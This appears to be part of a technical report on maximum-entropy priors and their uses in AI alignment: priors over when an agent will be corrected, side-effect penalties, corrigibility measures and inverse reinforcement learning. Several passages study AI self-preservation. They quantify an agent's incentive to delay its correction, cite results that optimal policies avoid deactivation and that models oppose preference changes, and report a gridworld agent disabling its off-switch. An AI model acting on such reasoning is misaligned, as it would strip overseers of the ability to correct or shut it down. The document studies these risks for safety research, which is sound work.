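In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), Jaynes argued that Bertrand's question has a single correct answer. He agreed that intuitions about which events are equally likely are unreliable, and proposed applying indifference to problems rather than events. If two problems leave us with the same knowledge, we should assign the same probabilities in both. Bertrand did not specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so if there is a definite answer, it can't depend on them.

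Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto the circle, and worked out what each requirement implies for r, the distance from the centre to the chord's midpoint:

1. Turning the circle makes no difference, so the probability per unit area depends only on r.
2. A smaller circle with the same centre poses the same problem, so the probability per unit area is proportional to r^(q − 2) for some positive q. The chance of a longer chord is then (½)^q. This step rules out uniform angles.
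3. A straw that crosses the circle usually also crosses one slightly to the side, and the same distribution must hold for both. This is possible only if q = 1, so the answer is ½.

Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a circle five inches across, and the lengths of the 128 chords they obtained fitted the prediction closely. He had good reason to expect this, because any other distribution would give different results for circles in different places, and nobody tosses straws precisely enough to produce such differences.

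Drory replies that the third step depends on producing the chords by tossing straws. Suppose someone instead throws darts, and each dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If the circle moves slightly, the midpoint stays where it is and the chord changes. Requiring that the circle's position make no difference now gives q = 2 and an answer of ¼. A third procedure uses a spinning needle to choose a point on the edge of the circle and then a direction from that point. The same symmetries give ⅓. Drory seems to be right that the answer depends on the choice of procedure. Jaynes's experiment confirms the answer for tossed straws, which is useful if we know that the chords were produced that way.

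Jaynes himself thought some problems had no solution of this kind. One is von Mises's puzzle, which asks how probable it is that a mixture known to be at least half wine is at least three-quarters wine. He suggested that the puzzle leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy every invariance.

His method works better when we know what kind of quantity we have. If all we know about a positive quantity σ is that it sets a scale, changing the units should not change our prior f. This requires f(σ) = a·f(aσ) for every positive a, and the only solution is f(σ) ∝ 1/σ. For the cubes, this prior has the same form for side length, area and volume, so the three descriptions no longer conflict. But its total over all sizes down to zero is infinite, so it gives no probabilities until we set a smallest size. The chance that the side is at most ½ foot is 0.70 if the smallest side is 0.1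 foot, and 0.85 if it is 0.01 foot. Jaynes accepted that no one is ever this completely ignorant about a quantity. He used priors like this one as the base measure, then used maximum entropy to add what people know.

### Jeffreys and reference priors

The statistician Harold Jeffreys built his prior from the experiment that will provide the data. For an unknown parameter θ, the Fisher information I(θ) is the average of −d² ln p(data|θ)/dθ². It is large where the data would distinguish sharply between neighbouring values of θ. The Jeffreys prior is

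p(θ) ∝ √I(θ).

Changing the parameter from θ to φ multiplies the information by (dθ/dφ)² and therefore multiplies its square root by |dθ/dφ|, which is how a probability density has to change. The prior therefore expresses the same beliefs whichever parameter one uses. As *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sets out, the prior is constant for a parameter that only shifts the data and proportional to 1/σ for one that only rescales them. Neither prior can be normalised over an unlimited range, so users have to check that the data give a proper posterior.

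The prior depends on the experiment, so the answer does too. If an inspector will measure the cubes with a ruler whose typical error is the same for every size, the Jeffreys prior is uniform in side length, and the chance of a side of at most ½ foot is ½. If the inspector will weigh them on scales with a constant error, the prior is uniform in volume and the chance is ⅛. Much as with the agents with different sensors, switching instruments would change the inspector's beliefs about cubes that nobody has measured.

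Different invariance arguments can also give different priors for the same parameter. Jaynes considered a chemist with an unlabelled jar of some compound. When one small sample dissolves in water, the chemist infers at once that the rest will too. Let θ be the probability that a sample dissolves.

| Prior for θ | Argument for it | Probability that the next sample dissolves |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Indifference between values of θ | ⅔ |
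| ∝ 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | Jeffreys's rule | ¾ |
| ∝ 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | Jaynes's transformation groups | Effectively 1 |

The last of these is known as Haldane's prior. Jaynes derived it by imagining a population whose members hold conflicting views about θ, and requiring that giving them all the same new evidence leave the overall spread of opinion unchanged. Jaeger offers a further justification based on invariance in *A Representation Theorem and Applications to Measure Selection and Noninformative Priors*. But Jaynes did not recommend this prior for every case. Updating it on one success and one failure gives the uniform distribution, so he thought the uniform prior suited someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible. On that view, the choice of prior depends on whether both outcomes are known to be possible, which the words "complete ignorance" do not specify.

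Jeffreys's rule is less satisfactory with several parameters, and he modified it for problems that involve both a location and a scale. Reference priors, which José Bernardo and James Berger developed, are the main alternative. They maximise the information the data are expected to add about the parameter of interest. *The formal definition of reference priors* (2009) proves that they too are consistent under a change of parameter, but notes that they may depend on the sample size when observations are not independent. With several parameters, the user also has to rank them by importance, and different rankings can give different priors. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) accepts reference priors as a fallback convention when prior information is missing, as long as nobody thinks they represent ignorance.

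### Declaring a base measure, or using several

A more direct remedy is to state the base measure and convert it along with everything else when the description changes. If p and q are two densities for side length, converting both to volume divides each by the same factor |dy/dx|, which cancels in the ratio p/q. Relative entropy is therefore the same in both descriptions. The relative entropy of the uniform-volume distribution with respect to the uniform-side distribution is 0.43 nats whether it is calculated using side length or volume. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2000) proves a similar result for finite lists. Once the base measure is fixed, maximising entropy relative to it gives the same answer in every description that can express the constraints and the question.

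Halpern and Koller show that a method that minimises relative entropy from a prior is unaffected by a faithful translation exactly when the priors in the two descriptions match. Plain maximum entropy depends on the description only because it starts with equal weights. Splitting every possibility into the same number of finer ones leaves its answer unchanged, but splitting only some of them can change it.

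Declaring a base measure lets others challenge the choice, but somebody still has to make it. Physics shows that the right choice can be an empirical matter. Suppose each of two particles can be in either of two states. If we count the particles as distinguishable, there are four arrangements, and the probability that the particles share a state is ½. If we count only how many are in each state, there are three arrangements, and the probability is ⅔. If two particles can never share a state, the probability is 0. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, photons follow the second rule, electrons the third and no known particles the first, which nobody could have worked out from indifference alone.

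Someone who can't justify any single base measure can use a set of them and report the range of answers. If the set contains every possible prior, the answer no longer depends on the description, but the method is then little more than deduction, and for the cubes it shows only that the probability is between 0 and 1. Smaller sets allow stronger conclusions. Halpern and Koller consider the set of all distributions that make the separate parts of a system independent. Using this set keeps independence as a default, and the conclusions stay the same under any translation that redescribes each part on its own.

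The statistician Peter Walley proposed a set of priors for categories such as colours. After k reds in n draws, these priors put the probability that the next draw is red between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s), where s is a positive constant. Before any draws, the range is 0 to 1. With s = 2, eight reds in ten draws narrow it to between 0.67 and 0.83, however finely one divides up the other colours. This seems the most honest way to represent ignorance about the categories. But the user still has to choose s, and an agent that has to act on a range of probabilities needs a further rule for choosing what to do.

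### Safe and unsafe uses

Building on the worst-case defence, Grünwald treats the maximum-entropy distribution as a good strategy for a particular prediction game, but possibly a poor guide to other questions about the same situation. He classifies uses by how far the answer to the question can be trusted. A use is safest if the answer is correct for every distribution that fits the constraints. It is less safe if the answer could be wrong but is the same for every base measure under consideration. He calls a use ill-defined if the answer changes with the base measure.

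If the spinner that lands on 1, 2 or 3 with an average of 2.25 pays £10 per point, the expected payment is £22.50 whatever the true distribution. But the maximum-entropy probability of a 1 depends on how the outcomes are listed. With three outcomes, it is 0.216. If the section marked 3 has a red half and a blue half, and these are listed as separate outcomes, there are four outcomes. Making them equally likely already gives an average of 2.25, so the constraint has no effect and the probability of a 1 is 0.25. Grünwald shows that if every base measure is allowed, the answers that don't change are exactly those that are correct for every distribution that fits the constraints, and maximising entropy isn't needed to find them.

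Grünwald's partial remedy is to give equal weight to each value of the quantity whose average is known, and to answer only questions that this value determines. For the spinner, that means equal weights for 1, 2 and 3. The probability of a 1 is then 0.216 even for someone who distinguishes red from blue. The number doesn't determine whether a 3 is red or blue, and for such questions he advises people to "refrain from using MaxEnt altogether". The same advice covers the colourful object, about which we know no averages. The remedy makes answers stable, but they can still be wrong, since a real spinner with an average of 2.25 might never land on 1.

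### Three questions to ask of each use

Every remedy that gives a definite probability needs something besides ignorance, such as a physical process, a planned experiment or a declared measure. To judge a use of maximum entropy, one therefore has to find out where its inputs came from. The rest of the report asks three questions of each use in alignment:

1. **Are the constraints known or assumed?** An average from a large sample is known. An average that someone picked because the formula needed one is assumed, and so is the decision to fix an average instead of, for example, the average of a logarithm.
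2. **What fixes the base measure: a symmetry, a known generating process, or convenience?** The matching faces of a die are a symmetry, and tossing straws is a known process. Making side length uniform because the factory's catalogue lists cubes by side is a convenience, and a catalogue that listed volumes would give a different answer.
3. **Does the use match the defence that licenses it?** The worst-case defence, for example, supports a forecast scored by log loss, but not the choice of a single best action.

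## Priors over when an AI will be corrected

Developers who give an AI system the wrong reward function can replace it once they notice the mistake, but by then the system may have done something irreversible. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of an error in its reward function, damage that remains even if the function is corrected immediately. How careful such a robot should be depends partly on its correction time, the step at which humans replace its provisional objective with the intended one. Developers rarely know this time in advance, but they can use maximum entropy to choose a probability distribution over it.

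### Keeping other goals within reach

The 2019 work introduced a method called attainable utility preservation, which discourages an agent from changing what it could achieve if it had some other goal. The designer supplies the ordinary reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each auxiliary function, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could go on to earn after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent trains on

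R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Breaking a vase changes how well the agent could do at every goal that involves the vase, so it incurs a penalty even if R doesn't mention vases.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. In one, the agent has to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where it can't get it back out. As few as five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve a few random goals usually also preserves its ability to achieve the one its designers intended.

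*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to much larger simulated worlds. In both versions the designer picks the weight λ, which the 2019 paper loosely interprets as the designer's belief about how wrong R might be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the weight while the agent operates, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. A designer can also set the weight using the expected correction time.

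### The delayed specification game

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe the situation as a game between a human and an AI agent:

1. The human has a true reward function R. The agent knows only a probability distribution D over the functions it might be.
2. The agent acts. It sees the state of the world but learns nothing more about R.
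3. At a random step T, the correction time, the human reveals R in full.
4. From then on, the agent follows the best policy for R.

The only open question is what the agent should do before step T. One example is a driver with no passenger, who should wait somewhere convenient for many possible passengers.

Let R̄(s) be the reward in state s averaged over D. Let V(s) be the average optimal value, the total discounted reward that the agent could expect from state s onwards if it learned R there, again averaged over D. The agent's expected total is then

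E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^(T−1)R̄(s_(T−1)) + γ^T V(s_T)].

Every term except the last rewards the agent for acting on its best guess, and the last rewards it for being in a good position when the correction comes. If the correction never comes, maximising R̄ is optimal. If it comes at step 0, the agent never uses its provisional policy, so all provisional policies are equally good.

### The argument for a geometric prior

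Solving the game requires a distribution for T. Turner and colleagues suppose that "we only know that we expect to correct the agent" at some average step, t_avg. The maximum-entropy distribution over whole steps with a known mean is geometric, so they recommend a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent not yet corrected has the same chance, p = 1/t_avg, of being corrected at each step.

A constant hazard rate also makes the problem much easier, because the correction time is then memoryless. The distribution over the remaining time until correction is the same however long the agent has already waited. The agent can therefore follow a stationary policy, one that depends on the state but not on the time.

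To find this policy, note that the chance of still waiting after i steps is (1 − p)^i, and the chance that the correction comes at exactly step t is (1 − p)^(t − 1)p. Substituting these into the agent's expected total gives

Σ [(1 − p)γ]^i R̄(s_i) + (p/(1 − p)) Σ [(1 − p)γ]^t V(s_t),

where the first sum starts at i = 0 and the second at t = 1. Multiplying by 1 − p, and adding a term for the starting state that the agent can't affect, turns this into an ordinary discounted sum. This is Theorem 2.9: the agent should maximise the modified reward

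R′(s) = (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ in place of γ. If t_avg is 10 and γ is 0.99, then R′ = 0.9R̄ + 0.1V and the new discount factor is 0.891. Standard methods solve problems of this form efficiently, whereas problems with a hidden reward function are in general intractable.

The same solution can be written as a penalty. The agent receives R̄ and loses p/(1 − p) for every unit by which its average optimal value is lower than it would have been under a fixed default policy, such as doing nothing. If the mean correction time is 10, this weight is 1/9. The expected correction time therefore sets the penalty weight, as λ does in attainable utility preservation, although that method also penalises increases. Turner and colleagues did not derive the method as a solution to the game, and they describe the choice of default and of how to measure change as "more of an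 art than a science".

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) had already assumed the same prior. Its agent receives extra reward for remaining able to perform an unknown later task. At each step the new task arrives with probability 1 − γ, because the paper interprets the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues. With γ = 0.9, the mean wait for a new task is again 10 steps, but here it comes from the designer's choice of discount factor, not from any knowledge of when new tasks arrive.

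### What the experiments tested

Turner and colleagues compared two agents in two gridworlds, one that maximised the reward it was given and one trained with attainable utility preservation. They scored both on 1,000 random objectives that neither had seen, as if a human had revealed each one at step 10.

| Gridworld | Objectives on which the side-effect-averse agent did better | Mean advantage | Median advantage |
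|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid wedging a crate in a corner | 780 of 1,000 | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| Avoid bumping into a pacing human | 493 of 1,000 | 1.22 | −0.03 |

The second result is no better than chance, and the experimenters do not know why the two results differ. The random objectives also gave the averse agent an advantage, since they came from the same distribution as the auxiliary functions it had trained on. The results were clearer for an objective that rewards reaching the goal and penalises the side effect. On that objective, the averse agent scored 472 and 495 points more than the plain one. When the experimenters reversed the objective, it scored only 2 and 20 points less.

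These experiments support the idea of keeping options open, at least in the first gridworld. They don't test the geometric prior, because the correction always came at step 10. A test would have to draw correction times from several distributions and compare agents with different priors over those times.

### How the prior changes an agent's caution

Suppose a robot's developers expect to correct it at step 10 on average. The robot has a single opportunity to take an irreversible shortcut, such as stripping a machine for parts. According to its best guess, the shortcut earns 1 extra unit of reward at every step until the correction. After the correction, the robot will be L units worse off by its true reward function. With τ steps left until the correction and γ = 0.99, the shortcut is worthwhile if

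E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ − 1)] > L · E[γ^τ].

The largest L that satisfies this measures how reckless the robot is. For the geometric prior, this value is 1/(pγ), or about 10.1, no matter how long the robot has waited.

A developer who instead knows only that the correction will come by step 19 would use a uniform prior over steps 1 to 19. Its mean is also 10, but its hazard rate rises from 1/19 at the first step to 1 at the last.

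A third developer might think that the hazard rate is constant without knowing what it is. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning Over Multiple Horizons*, build on a result that Sozou published in 1998 about this kind of uncertainty. If the hazard rate λ is known, the chance of still waiting at time t is exp(−λt). If the developer has an exponential prior over λ with mean k, that chance becomes

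∫ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

With k = 0.1 this is 1/(1 + 0.1t), which economists call a hyperbolic curve. The hazard rate starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.05 after ten steps, because each step without a correction is evidence that corrections are rare. Half of all corrections come within ten steps, but the mean time to correction is infinite.

| Prior | Chance of correction at steps 1, 10 and 19, if none came earlier | Largest loss worth accepting just before those steps |
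|---|---|---|
| Geometric, mean 10 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10.1, 10.1, 10.1 |
| Uniform over steps 1 to 19 | 5.3%, 10%, 100% | 10.4, 5.6, 1.0 |
| Hyperbolic, mean hazard rate 0.1 | 9.1%, 5.0%, 3.4% | 26.0, 41.8, 56.0 |

A robot with the geometric prior is equally cautious throughout. A robot with the uniform prior becomes more cautious as the deadline approaches. If the shortcut would lose it 8 units, it would take the shortcut at the start but not at step 10. A robot with the hyperbolic prior becomes less cautious the longer its overseers stay silent, so it would reject a shortcut that loses 30 units at the start but take it at step 10. Without discounting, this robot would accept any finite loss, because its expected wait is infinite. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, find the same problem in general, since expected total reward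 can be infinite with this prior over the hazard rate and no other discounting.

The geometric and hyperbolic priors both come from maximising entropy. Maximising the entropy of the correction time, given its mean, yields the geometric prior. Maximising the entropy of the hazard rate, given its mean, yields an exponential prior over the rate, which produces the hyperbolic curve. A developer's statement that "we correct it every ten steps or so" could describe either mean, but the robot's caution stays constant under the geometric prior and declines over time under the hyperbolic one.

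The geometric prior also assumes more than its derivation suggests. Fedus and colleagues point out that discounting at a constant rate is consistent with a known, constant hazard rate, which they call a strong assumption. Suppose the robot is equally likely to have a diligent overseer, who corrects it with probability 1/5 at each step, or a lax one, who does so with probability 1/15. The mean correction time is still 10, but the hazard rate starts at 13.3%, falls to 9.3% by step 10 and approaches 6.7%, because a long time without correction suggests that the overseer is lax. Under the geometric prior, the hazard rate would stay at 10% however long the robot went uncorrected.

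Ease of computation is only a modest reason to prefer the geometric prior. As Schultheis and colleagues note, only a constant hazard rate is memoryless, so under any other prior the best policy depends on the time. But for the uniform prior, the designer can handle this by adding a step counter to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most 20.

### What one would have to know

The mean correction time is rarely known. A company that has corrected many similar systems could calculate it from its records, but those records would also show the distribution of correction times, which the company could use directly. A company without records has only someone's estimate, and that person could just as easily have estimated a deadline, a median or a rate.

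Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, show how much the prior depends on the kind of knowledge available in a similar problem. They consider someone who has to choose an algorithm without knowing when they will have to stop it, and recommend a maximum-entropy prior over that deadline. As before, the prior is uniform if the person knows the latest possible deadline, exponential if they know its average, and power-law (Pareto) if they know its order of magnitude. If they know the average and spread of its logarithm, the prior is log-normal.

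If applied to corrections, these priors would change an agent's caution over time in different ways. With a Pareto prior, the hazard rate is proportional to 1/t. If the earliest possible time is 1 and the mean is 10, the hazard rate is about 11% per step at step 10 and 1.1% at step 100. With a log-normal prior, the hazard rate rises and then falls, so as time passes without a correction, the agent becomes more cautious and then less cautious.

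To test whether the choice of prior matters in practice, Graham and colleagues used data on how long 972 configurations of a program that solves logic problems took on 20,118 problems. They found the best configuration for each of four priors and scored it under the others. The fourth prior was the log-Laplace, a two-sided relative of the Pareto. The worst result came from optimising for the Pareto when the true prior was log-Laplace, which achieved only 63% of the attainable utility.

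This figure probably overstates the importance of the shape, because the priors also had different time scales. The parameter that sets the scale was 5 for the uniform prior and 1 for the Pareto, but 0.1 for the exponential and the log-Laplace. Confusing the uniform with the Pareto lost at most 2.4% of the attainable utility, and confusing the exponential with the log-Laplace lost at most 0.6%. Confusing a prior from one pair with a prior from the other lost between 14% and 37%. Most of the loss seems to have come from getting the time scale wrong, and the user has to supply that scale when applying maximum entropy.

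The base measure is also a choice. The geometric prior comes from weighting all steps equally before fixing the mean. Jaynes's prior for a quantity known only to set a scale would give step t a weight of 1/t. With the same mean of 10, the maximum-entropy hazard rate would then start at about 27% and fall towards 2.7%. No symmetry or known process favours equal weights here, but they are convenient because they lead to a stationary policy.

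The worst-case defence of maximum entropy does not apply here either, because it covers forecasts scored by log loss and the robot is choosing an action. Suppose the correction comes at step 1 with probability 99% and at step 901 with probability 1%. The mean is 10, but at the start the shortcut is worthwhile only if it loses less than about 2 units, whereas a robot using the geometric prior would accept a loss of 10. More extreme distributions with the same mean lower the 2-unit limit to almost 1, so a robot that required a worst-case guarantee would have to refuse nearly every shortcut that involves a loss.

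In one case, the geometric prior is safe in Grünwald's sense, meaning that its answer is correct for every distribution that fits the constraint. If the robot doesn't discount, the shortcut's expected gain at the start equals the mean correction time, so the limit is exactly 10 for all of these distributions. This is why the geometric and uniform priors nearly agree at step 1 in the table. At later steps, the answer depends on the mean remaining wait, which the original mean does not determine.

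### When the agent can affect its own correction

Everything so far assumes that the correction time is independent of what the agent does. Maximum entropy treats quantities as independent when there is no evidence of a link, but here there is plenty of evidence. Designers usually correct a system because they have seen it make a mistake, so damage brings the correction forward only if they notice it. An agent may also avoid correction by moving out of its designers' reach.

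Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might prevent correction to pursue its present objective. The incentive can be large. Suppose a system earns 1 unit of reward per step from its provisional objective and gives no weight to what happens after the correction. With γ = 0.99 and a hazard rate of 10%, its expected discounted total is 9.2. Lowering the hazard rate to 1% raises that total to 50.3.

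An agent with the uncertainty that the game describes would have the opposite incentive. Learning the true reward function can't lower its expected total reward, so it would want the correction to come sooner. The same idea underlies the off-switch game. The agent might then press people for an answer before they had thought about it. Krakovna and colleagues' method includes a milder version of this incentive, because the new task is certain to arrive when the current one ends, so an agent can bring it forward by finishing quickly.

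Other work gives more reason to worry about resistance. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of environments most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, though the proof doesn't cover trained systems. *Utility Engineering* (2025) described to language models futures in which their preferences had changed, and measured how much the models valued those futures. Larger models were more opposed to such changes. This is evidence about stated preferences rather than behavior, but it doesn't support treating the correction time as independent of the system. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) observes that fixing problems through further training, as is usual, relies on models "either accepting modifications or being unable to resist".

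Attainable utility preservation tries to discourage resistance by penalising gains in ability as well as losses. An agent can achieve more if it avoids being shut down, so avoiding shutdown incurs a penalty. In one of the 2019 gridworlds, the agent had to leave its off-switch alone even if it failed at its task as a result. The version that learned without a model of its environment disabled the switch. The switch took two steps to work, but the penalty compared disabling it with waiting for only one step, so it missed most of the difference in ability. For an auxiliary goal that rewards staying on, with a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty was 1 when it should have been 250. Turner and colleagues suggest using a model to compare outcomes several steps ahead.

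*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent separate values instead of relying on a general preference for keeping options open. One of these values is access to the off-switch, which takes priority over the task, and another is low impact. The agent's own ability to achieve many goals then can't compensate for the loss of human control.

Designers could also let the hazard rate depend on the state, instead of assuming that correction is independent of the game. The best policy would still be stationary, so the mathematics would remain manageable. But designers would have to work out how each state affects the chance of correction. The mean correction time would also depend on the agent's policy, so there would be no single mean to use as a constraint.

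### Measuring how correctable an agent is

If an agent can affect its own correction, it would help to measure how much room it leaves for humans to change it. Turner has suggested using mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here X is the human's policy now and Y is the AI's policy at a later step. The measure is the largest mutual information between X and Y that any distribution over the human's possible policies can produce. If the human can reliably install any of eight policies, the measure is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It falls to zero if the AI disables the terminal the human would use or manipulates every human into installing the same policy.

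The measure borrows its form from empowerment, which applies the same idea to an agent's actions and their later effects. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why empowerment uses the largest mutual information that any distribution over actions can give. Suppose that 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. If every action is equally likely, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats, which suggests that the agent has almost no choice. The maximum, reached by putting half the probability on the last action, is log 2, or 0.69 nats, the correct value for two outcomes. Adding duplicate actions therefore doesn't change the maximum.

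The measure counts options even if they differ only in trivial ways. Suppose one AI lets its developers choose only whether it obeys a shutdown command, which gives 1 bit. Another always ignores the command but lets them set ten on/off switches that affect its behaviour only in situations that will never arise, which gives 1,024 possible policies and a score of 10 bits. Turner acknowledges that trivial modifications can inflate the measure, and offers it as a way to quantify one aspect of correctability, not as something for a capable AI to maximise. The measure also doesn't account for what the human has to go through to make a change, so an AI that killed its developer just before carrying out the developer's last instruction could still get a high score.

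Counting bits gives a distinction the same weight whether or not anyone cares about it. Average optimal value avoids this because a difference that affects no plausible reward function adds nothing to it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) argues that it measures an agent's own control better than empowerment does. In the paper's example, two states have equal empowerment, although only one lets the agent collect two rewards independently. A similar measure of human control could ignore the ten useless switches, but someone would first have to supply a distribution over the goals humans might want the AI to pursue.

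## Inferring rewards from behaviour

One way to learn which goals people want an AI system to pursue is to watch what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers look for a reward function that would explain a record of someone's behaviour. Developers could then train a system on that function instead of writing one by hand, which is hard even for simple tasks. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of teaching a robot to put a peg in a hole using only camera images.

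Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A commuter who always takes the main road may want to save time, avoid left turns or pass a bakery. A constant reward function also fits, because it makes every route optimal. So does one that gives any positive reward to the commuter's actual choice at each junction and zero to every other choice. Researchers who want a single answer need an assumption beyond the data, and many use the maximum-entropy principle.

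### Matching average features

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each path, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions, by a list of features f(path), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They assume that the reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, θ·f(path), with unknown weights θ. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 that an imitator whose average features match the demonstrator's also earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. But many distributions over paths have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy that satisfies

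Σ P(path) f(path) = the observed average of f.

This is the problem of Jaynes's die, with paths in place of faces and features in place of spots, so the solution has the same form:

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ).

The Lagrange multipliers are now the reward weights. To find them, one starts with a guess and calculates the average features the model predicts, then raises the weight of any feature whose average is higher in the demonstrations, lowers the others, and repeats until the averages agree. The same weights maximise the probability of the observed paths among models of this form.

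Suppose a commuter has three routes, with zero, one and two left turns. She takes the first on 75% of days, the third on 25%, and never the second, so she averages half a left turn per trip. If left turns are the only feature, the fitted weight is −0.83 per turn, and the maximum-entropy model gives the routes probabilities of 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12.

If the commuter cares only about left turns, an imitator who follows these probabilities does exactly as well as she does. That guarantee is safe in Grünwald's sense, so it doesn't need maximum entropy. Maximising entropy further specifies the probability of each route, and here it gives 27% to a route she never takes. If she takes the third route to pass the bakery, the guarantee fails too, because whoever chose which features to average left out bakeries.

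### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a network of over 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They discarded about 30% of the roughly 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted the weights on a fifth of the remaining trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

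| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-based | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure. Its lead in picking the most likely route was small, but on average it gave the drivers' real routes almost three times the probability that the action-based model did. These scores are evidence that the model predicts routes well, but they do not show that the fitted weights reflect what the drivers cared about, because nobody had measured that independently.

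The two best models differ in their base measure. Suppose that three equally good paths lead from A to B. At A the driver chooses between path 3 and a road that later splits into paths 1 and 2. The action-based model applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction, using the value of the best route onwards, so it gives path 3 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. Maximising entropy over complete paths gives each path a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues count the equal split as an advantage, since the action-based model would give the paths different probabilities on the return trip. But no symmetry or known process makes complete paths equally likely before rewards are taken into account. To save computing time, Ziebart and colleagues also fitted the reward weights using only a fixed set of reasonably good paths, which gives all other paths a base measure of zero.

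### When outcomes are random

A driver's choice of turns settles the path, but many actions have uncertain results. For these cases, the 2008 method multiplies the exponential of a path's reward by the probability of each chance event along it:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) × Π T(s′|s, a),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Suppose a driver can take a main road, worth 1 unit of reward, or an icy shortcut. Half the time the shortcut goes well and is worth 3 units, and half the time the car crashes, at a cost of 100. The main road gets a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7. The successful shortcut gets ½e³ ≈ 10.0 and the crash gets ½e⁻¹⁰⁰, or practically nothing. The model therefore predicts that the driver will take the shortcut 79% of the time, although it loses 48.5 units on average.

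Gleave and Toyer, who use a similar example, explain that the formula treats the agent as if it could trade reward for good luck. A good outcome with probability ½ is penalised by only log 2 units of reward, so a large enough prize outweighs any risk. Making the crash ten times worse leaves the 79% unchanged, so an observer who uses this model can't infer from a driver's caution how much the driver dreads a crash.

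In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) replace the original heuristic derivation of the 2008 formula with a rigorous one. They minimise the relative entropy D(P‖q) subject to the same feature averages, where the base measure q(path) is the product of the transition probabilities. They also show that a related method differs only in its base measure, which also includes the action probabilities of a baseline policy. When all paths have the same length, the 2008 model is the special case in which that baseline picks actions uniformly at random. Their exact algorithm recovered rewards better than the approximate ones then in use.

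This derivation makes the base measure explicit, and part of that measure describes a known process, how the world responds to actions. But it does not remove the preference for risk. The prediction is still 79%, because the minimisation runs over all distributions over paths, including ones that no driver could bring about, such as taking the shortcut and almost never crashing.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired the method by holding the transition probabilities fixed and maximising only the entropy of the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when making each one. This quantity is the causal entropy:

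H(actions‖states) = Σ E[−log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

where the sum runs over time steps. Maximising it subject to the feature averages gives three equations. With r(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) for the reward and γ for the discount factor, they are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where the sum in the first runs over next states and the sum in the second over actions. Q is the value of taking an action and V is the value of being in a state. Researchers call the first two the soft Bellman equations. In the ordinary Bellman equations, which describe a perfect maximiser, V(s) is simply the largest Q(s, a). The soft version is a smoothed maximum. For two actions worth 1 and 0, it is 1.31. It also grows with the number of actions on the list, so splitting one action into several changes the model's predictions. If the task has a last step, one can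 solve the equations by working backwards from it.

For the icy shortcut, Q is the average of the two outcomes, −48.5, and the predicted chance of taking it falls below 1 in 10²¹. The causal and 2008 versions agree when nothing is random.

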